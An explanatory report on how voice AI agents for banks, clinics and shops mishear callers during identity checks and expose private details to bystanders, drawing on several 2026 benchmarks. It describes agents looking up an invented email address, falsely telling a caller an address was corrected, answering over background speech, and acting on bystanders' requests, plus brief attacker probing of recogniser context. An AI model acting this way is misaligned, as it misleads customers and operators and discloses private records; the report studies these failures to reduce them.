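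The recordings were not phone calls, and most of the words were ordinary names used in place of secrets. But the same error could occur on a clinic's phone line. Suppose the software matches the caller's number to a patient, opens that patient's record, and gives the speech recogniser the names of the patient's doctors. The patient's flatmate calls from the patient's phone and asks about an appointment with "Dr Miller". The recogniser writes "Dr Mellor", the name of the patient's psychiatrist, and the agent replies, "You'd like to see Dr Mellor?" The agent has disclosed the name before any identity check. An output check might well let the reply through, because in the transcript the caller appears to have said the name first. Züfle and Niehues note that someone could also deliberately use similar-sounding words to find out what the context contains.

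The researchers greatly reduced leakage by putting the word that the speaker actually says into the context beside the confidential one. This slightly reduced accuracy, and it was less effective for models that had also been trained on the confidential word. It is hard to use on an open phone line, where nobody knows in advance what a caller will say. A recogniser trained on specialist vocabulary and given no context recognised the target words well, with leakage near zero. The researchers consider this unrealistic for many organisations, which would have to repeat the expensive training for every new term.

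A simpler option for a clinic is to give the recogniser the names of all its doctors before authentication, since these are public and reveal nothing about the caller. "Dr Mellor" could still appear by mistake, but it would no longer point to this patient's record because the list includes every doctor. The clinic can add the patient's own details once the caller passes the identity check.

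## Simulated calls with honest callers

Most people who call a bank or a clinic are who they say they are, but a voice agent can still mishear them, and safeguards against callers who lie do little to prevent this. If a customer says "Kamila" and the software writes "Camila", the identity check may reject her. If it gets one letter of an email address wrong, it may open another customer's account or send her bills to a stranger.

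Researchers study these mistakes with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks in which a synthetic caller talks to the agent and software compares the result with the right answer. The most useful benchmarks from 2026 are set mainly in shops, airlines, phone companies, workplace help desks and an electricity company rather than in banking, patient care or government, though the identity checks are similar. All come from companies with a commercial interest in AI agents or in testing them.

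### The same tasks spoken and typed

*Tau-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested voice agents on 278 customer service tasks from a text benchmark, with synthetic callers speaking the customer's part. The callers wanted to return a purchase, change a flight or sort out a phone plan. To succeed, the agent had to leave the company's database in the right state and tell the caller what they needed to know.

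GPT-5 completed 85 percent of the tasks in text. Speech-to-speech systems from Google, OpenAI and xAI completed 31 to 51 percent when callers had American accents and a quiet line. They completed only 26 to 38 percent with varied accents, background noise, lost audio and interruptions.

Speech does not explain the whole gap, since GPT-4.1, an older text model without a separate reasoning stage, scored only 54 percent. The voice systems are also dated. According to Sierra's *Tau-Voice* web page, the best voice score rose from 30 percent for an August 2025 model to 67 percent for an April 2026 model. Sierra sells voice agents and employs most of the research team. Its own product was not tested, but poor scores for models on their own could still help it sell a finished product.

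Two reviewers examined 91 failed calls and found that authentication was the main bottleneck. Agents got names and email addresses wrong even when callers spelled them out, and could not continue until authentication succeeded. On some of the noisier calls, the agent stopped responding after several failed attempts.

### An email address that nobody gave

One of the calls Ray and colleagues publish in detail shows how an honest call could end in a disclosure. The caller, Mei Patel, wants to exchange a jigsaw puzzle and check her address. The shop's rules let the agent identify a customer by email address alone, or by name and postcode.

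Before Patel has given any personal details, the agent looks up "pat.doe@example.com", an address it has invented. No such customer exists, so the lookup fails and the agent asks her to identify herself. If Pat Doe had been a customer, the agent's rules would have allowed it to treat Patel as that person, and it could have read Pat Doe's address and orders to her. A misheard email address could have the same result if it belonged to another customer.

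If a shop requires a second detail that matches the same record, random errors will rarely open a stranger's account, because both details would have to be wrong in a way that fits one other person. The program can also block lookups of any value that isn't in the transcript of what the caller said, which would have stopped the lookup of the invented address.

Patel eventually passes the identity check by spelling her name and giving her postcode. The agent then reads out the full address on file, which has the wrong house number, and asks whether it is correct. Anyone who knew her name and postcode could have obtained the rest of that address. Asking Patel for the right address and silently comparing it with the one on file would have been safer. At the end, the agent says it has corrected the address on her orders, but it has changed only her profile, so her parcels could still go to the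 wrong house.

### Authentication on twelve systems

*EVA-Bench* (Bogavelli, Gauthier Melançon and colleagues, 2026) measured authentication separately from the rest of the call. The researchers work at ServiceNow, which sells workplace software that includes AI agents. Twelve systems each handled 213 scenarios five times on a clean line, for a total of 1,065 calls per system. The callers wanted help with airline bookings, healthcare staff records or IT problems, and many had to give licence numbers, employee numbers or one-time codes.

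The seven cascades authenticated 60 to 89 percent of these honest callers, and the three speech-to-speech systems authenticated 83 to 93 percent. Two hybrids, which take in audio directly but use separate software to speak, scored 84 and 92 percent. The lowest score came from a cascade that used the Whisper speech recogniser and the Qwen3.5 language model, and the highest came from OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-1.5.

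Some callers failed authentication because the agent went silent. One cascade, built on Ink-whisper and Claude Haiku 4.5, authenticated 65 percent of all callers but 86 percent of those whose calls ended properly. Several cascades tended to stop responding after a short answer such as "Yes, that's correct". Every kind of system had trouble with spelled-out names and codes, mostly during authentication. A bank that counts only rejected identity checks would miss the callers who failed because the agent went silent.

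Speech recognisers' accuracy on names, dates and codes ranged from about 59 percent to almost 100. Among the seven cascades, this accuracy had a correlation of 0.93 with the share of tasks completed. The usual measure of speech recognition, the share of words it gets wrong, obscures these errors because one wrong character makes a confirmation code useless but hardly affects the score for a long sentence.

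### Dates, names and medicines

*Tau-Elicitation* (Ray and Barres, 2026) tests only whether an agent can get a detail from a customer and store it exactly. Ray works at Sierra and Barres at Mercor, which supplies training data and evaluations to AI developers. In each of 200 tasks, the agent calls a customer to fill in a missing part of a record. The customer is unusually helpful, spelling accurately when asked and correcting any mistake the agent reads back. A matched text agent got all 200 right.

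The researchers tested four voice configurations, using models from OpenAI, Google and xAI. A task counted as a success only if the agent got it right on a quiet line, on a noisy line, and on a call with interruptions and restarts. By this standard, agents captured 60 percent of dates, 47 percent of phone numbers, 30 percent of people's names, 10 percent of postal addresses, 8 percent of email addresses and 2 percent of medicines (one success in 60).

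Half of the values were deliberately hard, such as rare surnames. On the quiet line alone, agents captured 64 percent of the easy values and 44 percent of the hard ones. These rates rose to 87 and 71 percent when the researchers prescribed a routine of asking, spelling or reading back, correcting and confirming. Agents evidently checked too little or checked badly when they decided for themselves when to do it. The routine added 21 to 28 seconds to a call.

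In these results, dates and phone numbers are the easiest details for an agent to capture, but birth dates and phone numbers are also among the easiest for an impostor to find. The bank in the test by Meyer and colleagues lets customers give either the address or the phone number on file. Based on these figures, customers who chose the phone number would be much less likely to fail the identity check because the agent misheard them.

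The low score for medicines matters most to clinics and pharmacies. The agents had no list of medicines to choose from, so a pharmacy could improve on that score by supplying one. The patient's own prescriptions would make the shortest list, but, like other details from the patient's record, they should reach the speech recogniser only after authentication.

### Three details, each heard correctly nine times in ten

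Suppose a bank asks for three details and its agent hears each correctly 90 percent of the time. If errors are independent, the agent hears all three correctly on 73 percent of calls (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), so 27 percent of honest callers fail at the first attempt.

Allowing one retry per detail raises the share of callers who pass to 97 percent (0.99 × 0.99 × 0.99), because the agent then gets a detail wrong only if it mishears it twice, which happens 1 percent of the time. The table also shows results for callers who instead get three attempts at the whole set, and for agents that hear each detail correctly only 80 percent of the time.

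| Rule | Honest callers rejected at 90% accuracy | Honest callers rejected at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 27% | 49% |
| One retry for each detail that fails | 3% | 12% |
| Three attempts at all three details | 2% | 12% |

The two retry rules reject about the same share of honest callers but differ greatly in how much they help an impostor. An agent that asks the caller to repeat only the failed detail reveals which one was wrong, so an impostor with 20 plausible values for each of three details needs at most 60 guesses. If the agent says only that the set does not match, the impostor has 8,000 combinations to try. However, this second rule also makes honest callers say more details aloud, about four on average compared with 3.3 under the first.

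The table probably overstates how often retries succeed, because a recogniser that mishears an unusual name once is likely to mishear it again. In Ray and Barres's tests, agents that both read a detail back and asked for its spelling corrected 35 percent of their initial errors. If one retry per detail succeeded only that often, 18 percent of honest callers would still fail at 90 percent accuracy.

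Ray and Barres also tested validation directly on calls that collected two or three details. When the agent submitted all the details together, 64 percent of calls ended with every detail correct. This rose to 82 percent when software checked each detail before the agent moved on and the agent retried any errors. Ray and Barres introduced the checks and retries together, so the test does not show how much each contributed.

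A bank cannot simply copy this method, because the test software knew every correct answer. The bank has nothing to compare a customer's new email address with. It does know the answers when it authenticates a caller, but confirming them one by one would help an impostor guess. It can still check the form of an answer without consulting the customer's record. Many account numbers and all standard payment card numbers contain a check digit, calculated from the other digits, which exposes any single wrong digit. If the check digit doesn't match, the agent can ask for the number again before it runs the identity check, without revealing anything about the account.

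### A gate that held on 99 percent of calls

*VAmoS Part Deux* simulates calls to an electricity company that has a verification gate, so it shows how such a gate performs when callers are honest. Fourteen systems each took 300 calls, in which a calm or angry customer made two to four requests about bills and payments. The researchers excluded 402 of the 4,200 calls because of faults in the test, mostly synthetic callers departing from their script. The researchers work at Veris AI, which built the simulation platform and stands to gain if companies decide their agents need more testing.

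Callers must give an account number, their full name and one more detail, which can be the last four digits of a card, a postcode or the amount of the last bill. A program compares the answers with the record and reports to the agent whether they match. After a mismatch, it gives the number of attempts remaining but not which detail was wrong. After three failures it blocks further attempts, though the agent can still transfer the caller to a person.

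The agents respected the gate on 99.0 percent of graded calls. Completion rates were far lower, from 17.3 percent for the weakest system to 44.7 percent for the strongest, Grok Voice. On 44.4 percent of graded calls, the agent respected the gate but did not make the right changes to the account.

A call passes the gate test if the agent neither uses an account tool nor reveals anything private before verification succeeds. If the agent mishears Kamila's name three times and the program locks her out, the call still passes because the agent has disclosed nothing. An agent that never answered anyone's questions would score 100 percent. The benchmark does not report how many callers were verified, so readers cannot tell how many the gate wrongly kept out.

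The 99.0 percent figure is also weak evidence of how the agent would handle impostors, because every caller was honest. The remaining 1 percent is about 36 calls. Few of those, if any, can have exposed a real record, because the program does not release one before verification. More likely, the agent tried an account tool too early or made something up.

The program accepts names that sound alike so that recognition errors don't lock people out. It uses Soundex, an indexing method that keeps a name's first letter and reduces the rest to a short code. On 1,027 of the 4,200 calls, about a quarter, the program verified the caller only because of this leniency. It still rejects "Kamila" for "Camila" because the first letters differ.

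Loose matching also admits some of the wrong people. John and Jane have the same Soundex code, so a husband and wife with those names and the same surname could each pass the name check as the other. If they live together, each probably also knows the other's postcode and can find the account number on a bill. It might be better to accept a sound-alike name only when the caller also gives a detail that others in the home are unlikely to know, such as a PIN.

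Honest callers may not notice that a call has failed. The synthetic callers believed they had got what they wanted on 2,072 calls, but 54 percent of those calls had failed. An agent can say it has recorded a payment when it has recorded the wrong amount or nothing. Customer satisfaction surveys would therefore miss many of these errors.

### When reading a detail back discloses it

Read-back is the usual remedy for mishearing. Ray and Barres followed 347 details that agents initially got wrong. Only 10 percent ended up correct when the agent did not check them, compared with 26 percent after read-back alone and 24 percent after spelling alone. The agents chose when to check, so the details they checked may have been harder or easier than the rest. Even after noticing a problem, agents often repeated the same error or invented a new value.

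The agent may also have the correct value but say it wrong. Bogavelli and colleagues found that GPT-Realtime-1.5 dropped a digit when reading out a ten-digit provider number and repeatedly said "P" for "C" in a facility code. A caller who hears such an error may ask the agent to change a detail it had stored correctly.

Read-back also gives anyone nearby a second chance to hear the detail. The graders in *VAmoS Part Deux* did not count repeating a caller's own words as a disclosure, so the 99.0 percent figure does not account for anything a bystander could learn this way.

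Read-back can also help an impostor if the agent takes the words from the record instead of from the caller. "You said Bradford, is that right?" only repeats what the caller said, but "I have Leeds on file, is that right?" reveals the answer. "Did you mean Camila with a C?" also reveals it if the agent asks because the record says Camila. Even "Could you repeat your postcode?" is a clue if the agent asks only when the postcode does not match.

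An agent can avoid this by finishing every read-back before it submits the details for checking. It can choose which details to read back based on the speech recogniser's confidence score or on whether the answer has a plausible form. If the check fails, it should give every caller the same reply and ask for all the details again. The instructions in *VAmoS Part Deux* similarly forbid the agent to guess which detail failed or to offer a corrected account number.

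### Spelling, partial read-back, keypad and text message

Spelling a detail aloud works on any phone, but it is slow and lets people nearby hear the detail clearly. Letters such as B, D and P also sound alike on a phone line. Saying "B for Bravo" helps human listeners, but not every AI agent handles it correctly. Spelling is best for names, which have few alternatives, and for details that would do little harm if overheard.

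A partial read-back repeats only some of a detail, such as the last four digits of an account number. If the agent gets one digit of a ten-digit number wrong, and each digit is equally likely to be the wrong one, reading back four digits catches the mistake only 40 percent of the time. The last four digits are also a poor choice for privacy, because companies often use them to identify customers. For example, the electricity company accepts the last four digits of a card as one of its three details. Reading back other digits would reveal less that could be used to identify the customer elsewhere.

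Keypad entry, which callers already know from card payment lines, also avoids speech recognition. The agent must not read back what the caller has typed, or people nearby will hear it. Names and email addresses are impractical to type on a keypad, but an identity check may not need them. Asking callers to type an account number and a PIN would prevent honest callers from being misheard, and most impostors would find these harder to supply than a name and postcode.

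Text messages are the best option for email addresses and other long details. The agent can text a link, and the customer can type the new address and check it on the screen. The text agent in Ray and Barres's test had a perfect score, which suggests that this would remove most capture errors other than the customer's own typing mistakes. The message should not contain the detail itself, because it may appear on a locked screen. It must go to the phone number already on file, because an impostor could supply a different one. People calling from a landline may be unable to receive it.

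### Callers whom agents hear badly

A small fall in accuracy can lock out many more honest callers. In the earlier example with three attempts, a fall from 90 to 80 percent per detail raises the share locked out from 2 to 12 percent. An agent that works for most customers could therefore lock out one group about six times as often, and the overall average might hardly change.

Accents affected some systems much more than others. In the shopping tasks of Ray and colleagues, adding accents alone cut success from 48 to 30 percent for xAI's system and from 71 to 60 percent for OpenAI's, while Google's went from 45 to 44. In tests by Bogavelli and colleagues, a French accent lowered task completion by an average of 10 percentage points for cascades but caused no significant loss of accuracy for speech-to-speech systems. The xAI result shows that speech-to-speech systems are not always this robust,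 so an organisation has to test the particular system it plans to use.

These tests cannot fully isolate the effect of accent because each accent has a different synthetic voice. The voices in the shopping tasks also differ in mood and pace, and one sounds far from the phone. Ray and Barres tested three systems and found gaps of 15 to 28 percentage points between the voices each system handled best and worst. The best voice was not the same for every system, and none of the systems did more checking for the voice it handled worst. A company could compensate by offering every caller the keypad or a text message from the start, rather than only after a failed attempt.

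None of the four benchmarks reports results for callers with speech impairments, who may face the greatest difficulty. Someone who stammers may pause long enough for the agent to take half a name as the whole answer. Someone whose speech is slurred after a stroke may fail every spoken attempt. *RW-Voice-EQ Bench* (2026) reports that emotion and ordinary conversational conditions expose recognition failures that tests on clean speech miss. People calling about a missing benefit or a frightening diagnosis are unlikely to sound like the speech in those tests.

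At the electricity company, agents completed an average of 38.7 percent of calls on a quiet line and 8.6 percent with a television playing in the caller's home. Nine of the fourteen systems completed fewer than 5 percent of calls with a television on. Street noise made no clear difference. The agents mistook the broadcast for the caller, answered it or cut off their own replies. During an identity check, an agent could take a newsreader's words as the caller's answer and use up one of three attempts. Some of the systems were tested without noise reduction, so a better configuration might help.

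A limit on failed attempts can further disadvantage callers whose speech the agent often misrecognises. If the program counts failures across calls to stop repeated guessing, it also counts every recognition error against the real customer. A company could reduce this problem by not counting attempts in which the recogniser had low confidence, provided it also capped total attempts.

Locked-out callers need another way to get through, and the agent cannot be relied on to offer it. In *VAmoS Part Deux*, agents transferred only 7.6 percent of angry callers and 4.1 percent of calm ones to a person, even though most calls failed. A program could instead transfer callers automatically after the second failed check. The human operator would need an equally strong check that does not depend on the same misheard words, such as a callback to the number on file. Otherwise, an impostor could fail twice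 on purpose to reach someone easier to persuade.

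## Experiments and user studies on people within earshot

A caller who passes every identity check may still be sitting next to a colleague, who may hear the caller give a birth date and the agent read out a balance. The microphone may also pick up the colleague's own conversation, which the agent could store, repeat or act on. These three risks need different safeguards. Switching off the loudspeaker stops the colleague from hearing the balance, but the colleague can still hear the birth date, and the microphone can still record the colleague's conversation.

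Experiments on AI models mostly examine how a model responds to a second voice. Evidence about people nearby overhearing a call comes largely from interviews with patients about their calls with human clinicians.

### Where people take private calls

For *GP remote consultations with marginalised patients and the importance of place* (2025), Humphrey, Cummins and colleagues interviewed 15 people at a foodbank, a migrants' advice centre and a community hub in London, as well as five GPs (family doctors) and other staff. Patients often had a wide time window for the doctor's call, so it could reach them anywhere. One woman who took hers in traffic felt she couldn't answer honestly because other drivers would see her crying. Another had to borrow her mother's phone, which meant telling her mother why she needed a doctor. One GP was surprised by how many patients took calls on the London Underground.

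The researchers deliberately recruited people with little money, some of them homeless or recently homeless, so the interviews do not show how common these problems are. But other patients have similar worries. Those interviewed for *Qualitative study of patient views on a ‘telephone-first’ approach in general practice* were concerned about getting a doctor's return call at work, on public transport or at home with family. In *Quality and safety issues highlighted by patients*, people feared that someone else would be the first to hear a message about a test result on the home answering machine.

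Everyone interviewed for *Patient Perceptions of Audio-Only Versus Video Telehealth Visits* was satisfied with the privacy of their phone and video visits. But interviews with people who have used remote care may miss those who avoided it because they had nowhere private to talk. In *Barriers and facilitators to telemedicine contraception among patients that speak Spanish*, privacy was not a main concern for patients who chose telemedicine, but two of the ten who attended in person said they had no private space at home.

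People may also say less when others can hear. Saleem, Ali and colleagues (2022), in *Patient perception regarding privacy and confidentiality*, surveyed 571 emergency patients in Karachi. About 85 percent denied having changed or left out information because someone might overhear. The other 15 percent include people who answered "neutral", so fewer admitted doing so. But nurses at the same hospital conducted the interviews, which may have discouraged patients from admitting they had misled staff.

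Clinicians seem to discuss privacy with patients fairly rarely. Most of the Australians in *Consumer preferences, experiences, and attitudes towards telehealth* said no clinician had ever explicitly discussed it with them.

### What the caller gives away

When a caller holds the phone to their ear, people nearby hear mainly the caller's side of the conversation. In a 2013 experiment, Veronica Galván and colleagues at the University of San Diego had people solve anagrams while a scripted conversation took place nearby. Those who heard one side of it, as a phone call, remembered more of it than those who heard both sides.

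Callers can also say aloud the facts most useful to an impostor. A patient quoted in *Opening Pandora's box in the emergency room* described hearing other patients' social security numbers from behind a screen.

The agent's questions determine how much the caller has to say aloud. An open greeting such as "How can I help you today?" makes the caller name the subject, whereas a keypad menu lets them select it by pressing a number. An agent could offer both and also take identity details by keypad.

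### Deciding by voice whom to tell

In *VoxPrivacy*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether speech models can keep one person's secret from another. Their 7,107 test utterances, about 33 hours of audio in English and Chinese, represent people using a shared home assistant. One person tells the assistant a secret, and later either that person or someone else asks about it.

The test has three levels. At the first, the speaker orders the assistant to tell nobody, so it should refuse everyone. At the second, the speaker says something like "let's keep this between us", and the assistant should answer only that speaker, whom it has to recognise by voice. At the third, the speaker gives no instruction, so the assistant has to infer that a remark such as a worry about medical results is private and share it only with the person who made it.

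The table gives accuracy in English. A model that answered everyone or refused everyone would score about 50 percent on the second and third levels.

| Model | Told to tell nobody | Told to tell only the speaker | Must infer that the fact is private |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, given text with speaker labels | 97% | 88% | 85% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81% | 76% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 66% | 55% |
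| Kimi-Audio | 73% | 50% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 41% | 48% | 50% |
| MiniCPM-o 2.6 | 27% | 50% | 48% |
| Kimi-Audio after extra training | 88% | 84% | 78% |

The three untrained open models that scored at or near 50 percent did no better than guessing when deciding whom to tell. They could follow a conversation between two people, though. When one speaker stated a harmless fact and another asked about it, the models answered correctly at least about 90 percent of the time.

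If owners and other people asked equally often, Gemini 2.5 Pro's scores on the second level imply that it gave information to the wrong person in about 23 percent of cases and refused the owner in about 25 percent. On the third level, the implied rates rose to about 31 and 36 percent. A bank could not accept either error rate.

Working out who was speaking seems to account for most of the difficulty in Wang and colleagues' tests. With speaker labels, Gemini 2.0 Flash lost only three points when it had to infer what was private. Without the labels, it scored 22 points lower on the second level and 30 points lower on the third. Wang and colleagues instead conclude that the main obstacle is common-sense reasoning rather than voice processing.

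The extra training used about 4,000 hours of similar dialogues, mixed with ordinary speech tasks so that the model kept its other abilities. This greatly improved the model's performance, but the training and test dialogues came from the same process, so the gain could be smaller on real conversations. On 586 utterances recorded by 18 volunteers, the trained model scored 88 percent on the second level and 80 percent on the third in English.

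Similar-sounding voices lowered accuracy on the second level from 84 to 78 percent for the trained model and from 66 to 61 percent for Gemini 2.0 Flash. This matters because relatives often sound alike and are also most likely to pick up each other's phones.

Newer models have improved less than one might expect. For *VoxSafeBench*, Wang and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on the volunteers' recordings. It scored 77 percent in English and 70 percent in Chinese, and still disclosed information to the wrong person about 36 percent of the time in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro had scored 75 and 71 percent in English on the two harder levels, though the two studies may have combined the levels differently.

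In *MSI-Bench*, Xiong, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested more recent models on short scenes with two or three speakers. In one set, someone tells the assistant to keep certain facts from a particular person, who then asks about them. Gemini 3.1 Pro handled 85 percent of the 96 English cases correctly but only 53 percent of the Mandarin ones. GPT Realtime 2.1, at its highest reasoning setting, handled 82 percent correctly in English and 72 percent in Mandarin. The assistant also had to carry out any legitimate request made earlier, so some of these failures may not be leaks.

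Even with speaker-labelled transcripts instead of audio, two Gemini models failed 10 to 22 percent of the cases about withholding facts or respecting another speaker's authority. A cascade that separates speakers perfectly could therefore still disclose information to the wrong person.

### From a shared speaker to a phone line

*VoxPrivacy* provides little evidence about how well an agent can authenticate someone at the start of a call, because a home assistant hears the secret from its owner and can compare that voice with the voice of anyone who asks for it later. A bank's agent gets the balance from a database and may never have heard the customer before, so without a stored voiceprint it has nothing to compare a new caller with.

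The test is more relevant when someone else takes over the phone. Suppose a customer passes the identity check, hears her balance and hands the phone to her son, who asks about last week's transactions. The agent, like the home assistant, has heard both voices within a few minutes. If it is no more accurate than these models, it might well mistake the son for his mother. Phone audio also covers a narrower range of frequencies than the audio in the test, which could make the voices harder to tell apart.

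Wang and colleagues argue that a separate voice check or permission system does not suit a shared assistant, because everyone would have to register and the household could no longer share a conversation. These objections are weaker for a bank, because its customers are already registered and it does not need to let a family share a session. The bank's software could require a new check whenever the voice appears to change, without relying on the language model to detect the change.

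Comparing voices cannot detect someone who listens in silence. A model with a perfect score on *VoxPrivacy* would refuse to tell a son his mother's balance if he asked, but would still read it aloud to her while he stood beside her.

### Hearing other people and answering anyway

An agent may be able to detect bystanders if they are talking. *VoxSafeBench* tested this using sensitive requests, such as those about pregnancy or redundancy, with conversation in the background. The models could warn the user, pause or decline. They received a general instruction to consider who was speaking and what was happening in the background, so an agent without that instruction might do worse.

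GPT-4o-Audio answered 92 percent of the requests as if nobody else were there. When the researchers asked whether another person was speaking, it correctly said so in 58 percent of cases. It therefore often detected the background speech without changing its answer.

Gemini 3 Pro did much better by the benchmark's measure, which counts any response that acknowledges the lack of privacy. It acknowledged this in 94 percent of cases across the two languages and in 91 percent in English. But in English it usually gave a warning and then answered immediately:

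- it warned the user and then answered in 62 percent of cases
- it withheld the answer in 29 percent
- it answered without a warning in 9 percent.

If a clinic's agent behaved this way on 100 calls with other people nearby, it would give the answer aloud on 71 of them. A warning protects the caller only if the agent then waits long enough for them to leave the room or turn off the loudspeaker.

The test results do not include how often the models would warn someone who was alone. An agent that mistook a radio for a visitor could give a warning on every call, and people would soon learn to ignore it. A warning also could not help the user whose own question had already revealed the pregnancy.

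### Keeping bystanders' words out

A voice agent can also expose the bystander. *Protecting Bystander Privacy via Selective Hearing in Audio LLMs* (Zhan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark to test whether a model can ignore people in the background. Pairs of volunteers, one as the main speaker and the other as the bystander, recorded 100 clips of everyday situations, such as a coffee shop or a waiting room. The researchers made another 100 clips from recordings of meetings, with the bystander 10 decibels quieter than the main speaker.

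Each clip has five multiple-choice questions about the main speaker and five about the bystander, and each question has an option equivalent to "I don't know". In general mode, the model should answer all ten. In selective mode, the researchers describe the main speaker and tell the model to listen only to that person, so it should choose "I don't know" for all questions about the bystander.

Gemini 2.5 Pro correctly answered 97 percent of the questions about the main speaker, both in general mode and when told to ignore the bystander. In general mode, it also correctly answered 66 percent of the questions about the bystander. When told to ignore the bystander, it chose "I don't know" for only 59 percent of those questions, compared with 45 percent for GPT-4o-Audio and 31 percent for Kimi-Audio. The remaining answers include wrong guesses, so Kimi-Audio revealed what the bystander said in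 fewer than 69 percent of cases.

A model could do well in selective mode by refusing everything. Llama-Omni 2 chose "I don't know" for 87 percent of the questions about bystanders, but it answered only 33 percent of those about the main speaker. The researchers therefore combine the four accuracies (main speaker and bystander, in each mode) using the harmonic mean:

4 ÷ (1/a + 1/b + 1/c + 1/d)

A single low accuracy lowers this score sharply. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 75.8 percent, the best result among models without special training, with accuracies of 97.3, 97.0, 65.5 and 59.2 percent. Llama-Omni 2 scored 34 percent.

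As a remedy, the researchers trained two open models on 3,768 further clips. Each question came with two instructions, one to answer normally and one to refuse if the question was about the bystander. The share of correct refusals rose from 32 to 96 percent for Step-Audio-2-mini and from 48 to 94 percent for Qwen2.5-Omni. Step-Audio-2-mini's combined score reached 91.7. Both models also refused more than 90 percent of open-ended questions about the bystander.

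The training taught the models to refuse questions about the bystander, but they may still have been able to use what the bystander said. When the researchers removed the "I don't know" option, the trained Qwen model picked the correct answer about the bystander 55 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for random guessing. A recording of the call would also still contain the bystander's words. The researchers caution that the models may fail when there is more than one main speaker, which would include a call where a daughter helps her father with his pension.

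*Listening Alone, Understanding Together* (Srivastava and Jain, 2026) proposes filtering earlier, with an assistant that checks voices as it listens and captures only its owner's speech. The assistant then looks for gaps in the one-sided transcript and asks other people's assistants for the missing information. In tests, it detected 91 percent of the gaps. A bank could use the voice filter to keep only the authenticated caller's speech. But it would have to compute a voice profile for every caller, which may itself require consent, and the filter might cut out an interpreter or carer whom the caller wants on the line.

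### Speaking out of turn

A live agent also has to recognise when people are talking to each other. Xiong and colleagues ended some of their scenes before anyone had addressed the assistant, so the right response was silence. In English, Gemini 3.1 Pro spoke anyway in 22 percent of cases and GPT Realtime 2.1 at its highest setting in 28 percent. Gemini 3.5 Flash spoke in 48 percent, despite having the second-best overall score.

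If an agent on loudspeaker replies to speech that wasn't addressed to it, it could disclose something the caller never asked it to say. If a patient turns to her husband and mutters "I wonder what they found", an agent with her test results might tell them both. Background television could also trigger a reply, and it ruined most of the simulated calls to the electricity company.

The agent might also carry out a bystander's request. In another set of scenes, someone asked for an action that was another speaker's to decide, and that speaker had approved it, rejected it or not yet decided. GPT Realtime 2.1 handled 87 percent of the English cases correctly, and Gemini 3.1 Pro 76 percent. When that speaker had said nothing either way, the open models went ahead in 29 percent of cases. A program that asks the authenticated customer to confirm any change would catch many of these errors, as long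 as it did not accept a "yes" from someone else nearby.

Models can also attribute to bystanders words they never said. As background speech got quieter, Gemini 3.1 Pro missed more of it and indicated less often that it had missed something. At the quietest level, it did so for only 6 percent of its misses. A note in a customer's file that "her partner mentioned a second account" could therefore be made up.

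### The cash machine's earphone socket

Some people need to hear private information because they cannot read it. In 2015, Tousif Ahmed and colleagues at Indiana University interviewed 14 people with visual impairments about privacy. The participants' concerns included bystanders overhearing private conversations or reading their screens. A person who cannot see who is nearby may also find it harder to answer when an agent asks whether anyone is listening.

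US accessibility rules dealt with a similar problem at cash machines. The 2010 ADA Standards for Accessible Design, which implement the Americans with Disabilities Act, require the machines to speak and to give every user the same degree of privacy for input and output. The speech must come through a mechanism readily available to all users, such as a standard earphone socket or a telephone handset.

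A blind customer who wants her balance from a cash machine plugs in her earphones, hears the instructions and enters her PIN on keys she can identify by touch. The machine may play a tone for each digit instead of naming it, just as the screen shows asterisks. She then hears the balance, and can adjust the volume, interrupt the speech or have it repeated. The machine must also speak the receipt information she needs to check the transaction. Notes accompanying the standard suggest an option to blank the screen so that nobody behind her can read it.

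The customer gets the same information as everyone else, and her privacy does not depend on the machine detecting who is nearby. A phone service can offer much of this, since callers can hear private information through the earpiece or a headset and enter their PIN on the keypad. An agent could also let callers interrupt an answer or hear it again, and confirm each key press with a neutral tone.

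Unlike the cash machine, a bank's agent cannot control the caller's audio, and it generally has no information about whether the phone is on loudspeaker. Keypad entry may even make it more likely that others overhear a blind caller using a touchscreen, because a screen reader can speak the digits aloud, and some phones can switch to loudspeaker when the caller takes the phone from their ear to type. The bank should test keypad entry with screen readers and offer alternatives, such as approval in its app with earphones connected.

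Callers should not have to explain a disability to get one of these options. The 12 disabled people interviewed for *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) preferred to tell AI assistants what they needed rather than name their condition. An agent can accept "please don't make me type" without asking why, which also keeps people nearby from hearing the reason.

### Callers who cannot speak freely

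For a person with an abusive partner, the bystander may be the main threat. The GPs interviewed by Humphrey and colleagues worried that a partner might deliberately listen in to limit what a patient could say. They noticed cues such as "I can't talk right now" or a request to ring someone else's number. One said that if a husband answered, she would insist on speaking to the woman alone or else book an appointment in person. The study relied on the doctors' accounts and did not measure whether this approach kept patients safer.

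A voice agent could copy the switch to an in-person appointment more safely than the insistence on speaking to the woman alone. A husband who hears "I need to speak to you without your husband" over a loudspeaker learns that the clinic suspects something. He would learn much less from "We'd like to book you a routine appointment." If the agent asks every caller whether it is a good time to talk, the question reveals nothing about this caller.

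A frightened person may say "yes" with the abuser listening, so the answer does not prove privacy. The agent also cannot rely on hearing the fear. In the test of the $8,400 transfer, voice systems nearly always ignored fear unless they were told to look for coercion.

A mobile caller to 999, Britain's emergency number, who cannot talk can press 55 when prompted, and the operator transfers the call to the police. The police call handler then tries to communicate through yes-or-no questions. A clinic could similarly let patients choose a key in advance that means "end this call normally and contact me another way". The agent should not say what the key means during the call.

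Written messages can also put patients at risk. In a 2018 study of technology and partner abuse with 89 participants, Diana Freed and colleagues found that abusers often used the ordinary interface of a victim's phone or account. An abuser with that access could read a text message hours after the call, when the patient might no longer be able to hide it.

### Four ways to say less aloud

None of the four benchmarks compares these behaviours on real calls. The table shows the closest evidence described so far and the likely disadvantages for callers who depend on speech.

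| Behaviour | What people nearby may still hear | Closest evidence | Cost to callers who need speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask whether the caller can talk privately | The question on loudspeaker, and the caller's answer | Wang and colleagues tested warnings, but the best model often answered without waiting | An extra exchange; some callers never have privacy |
| Ask yes-or-no questions | The question, if the phone is on loudspeaker | British police use them with silent callers | More exchanges, and more chances for recognition errors |
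| Withhold amounts until the caller asks | Only the general subject | No direct test in these benchmarks | An extra exchange; callers have to know they can ask |
| Move to a written channel | Nothing, unless a device reads the message aloud | GPs switch to in-person care, a related remedy | It can exclude people who cannot read the message or lack a suitable phone |

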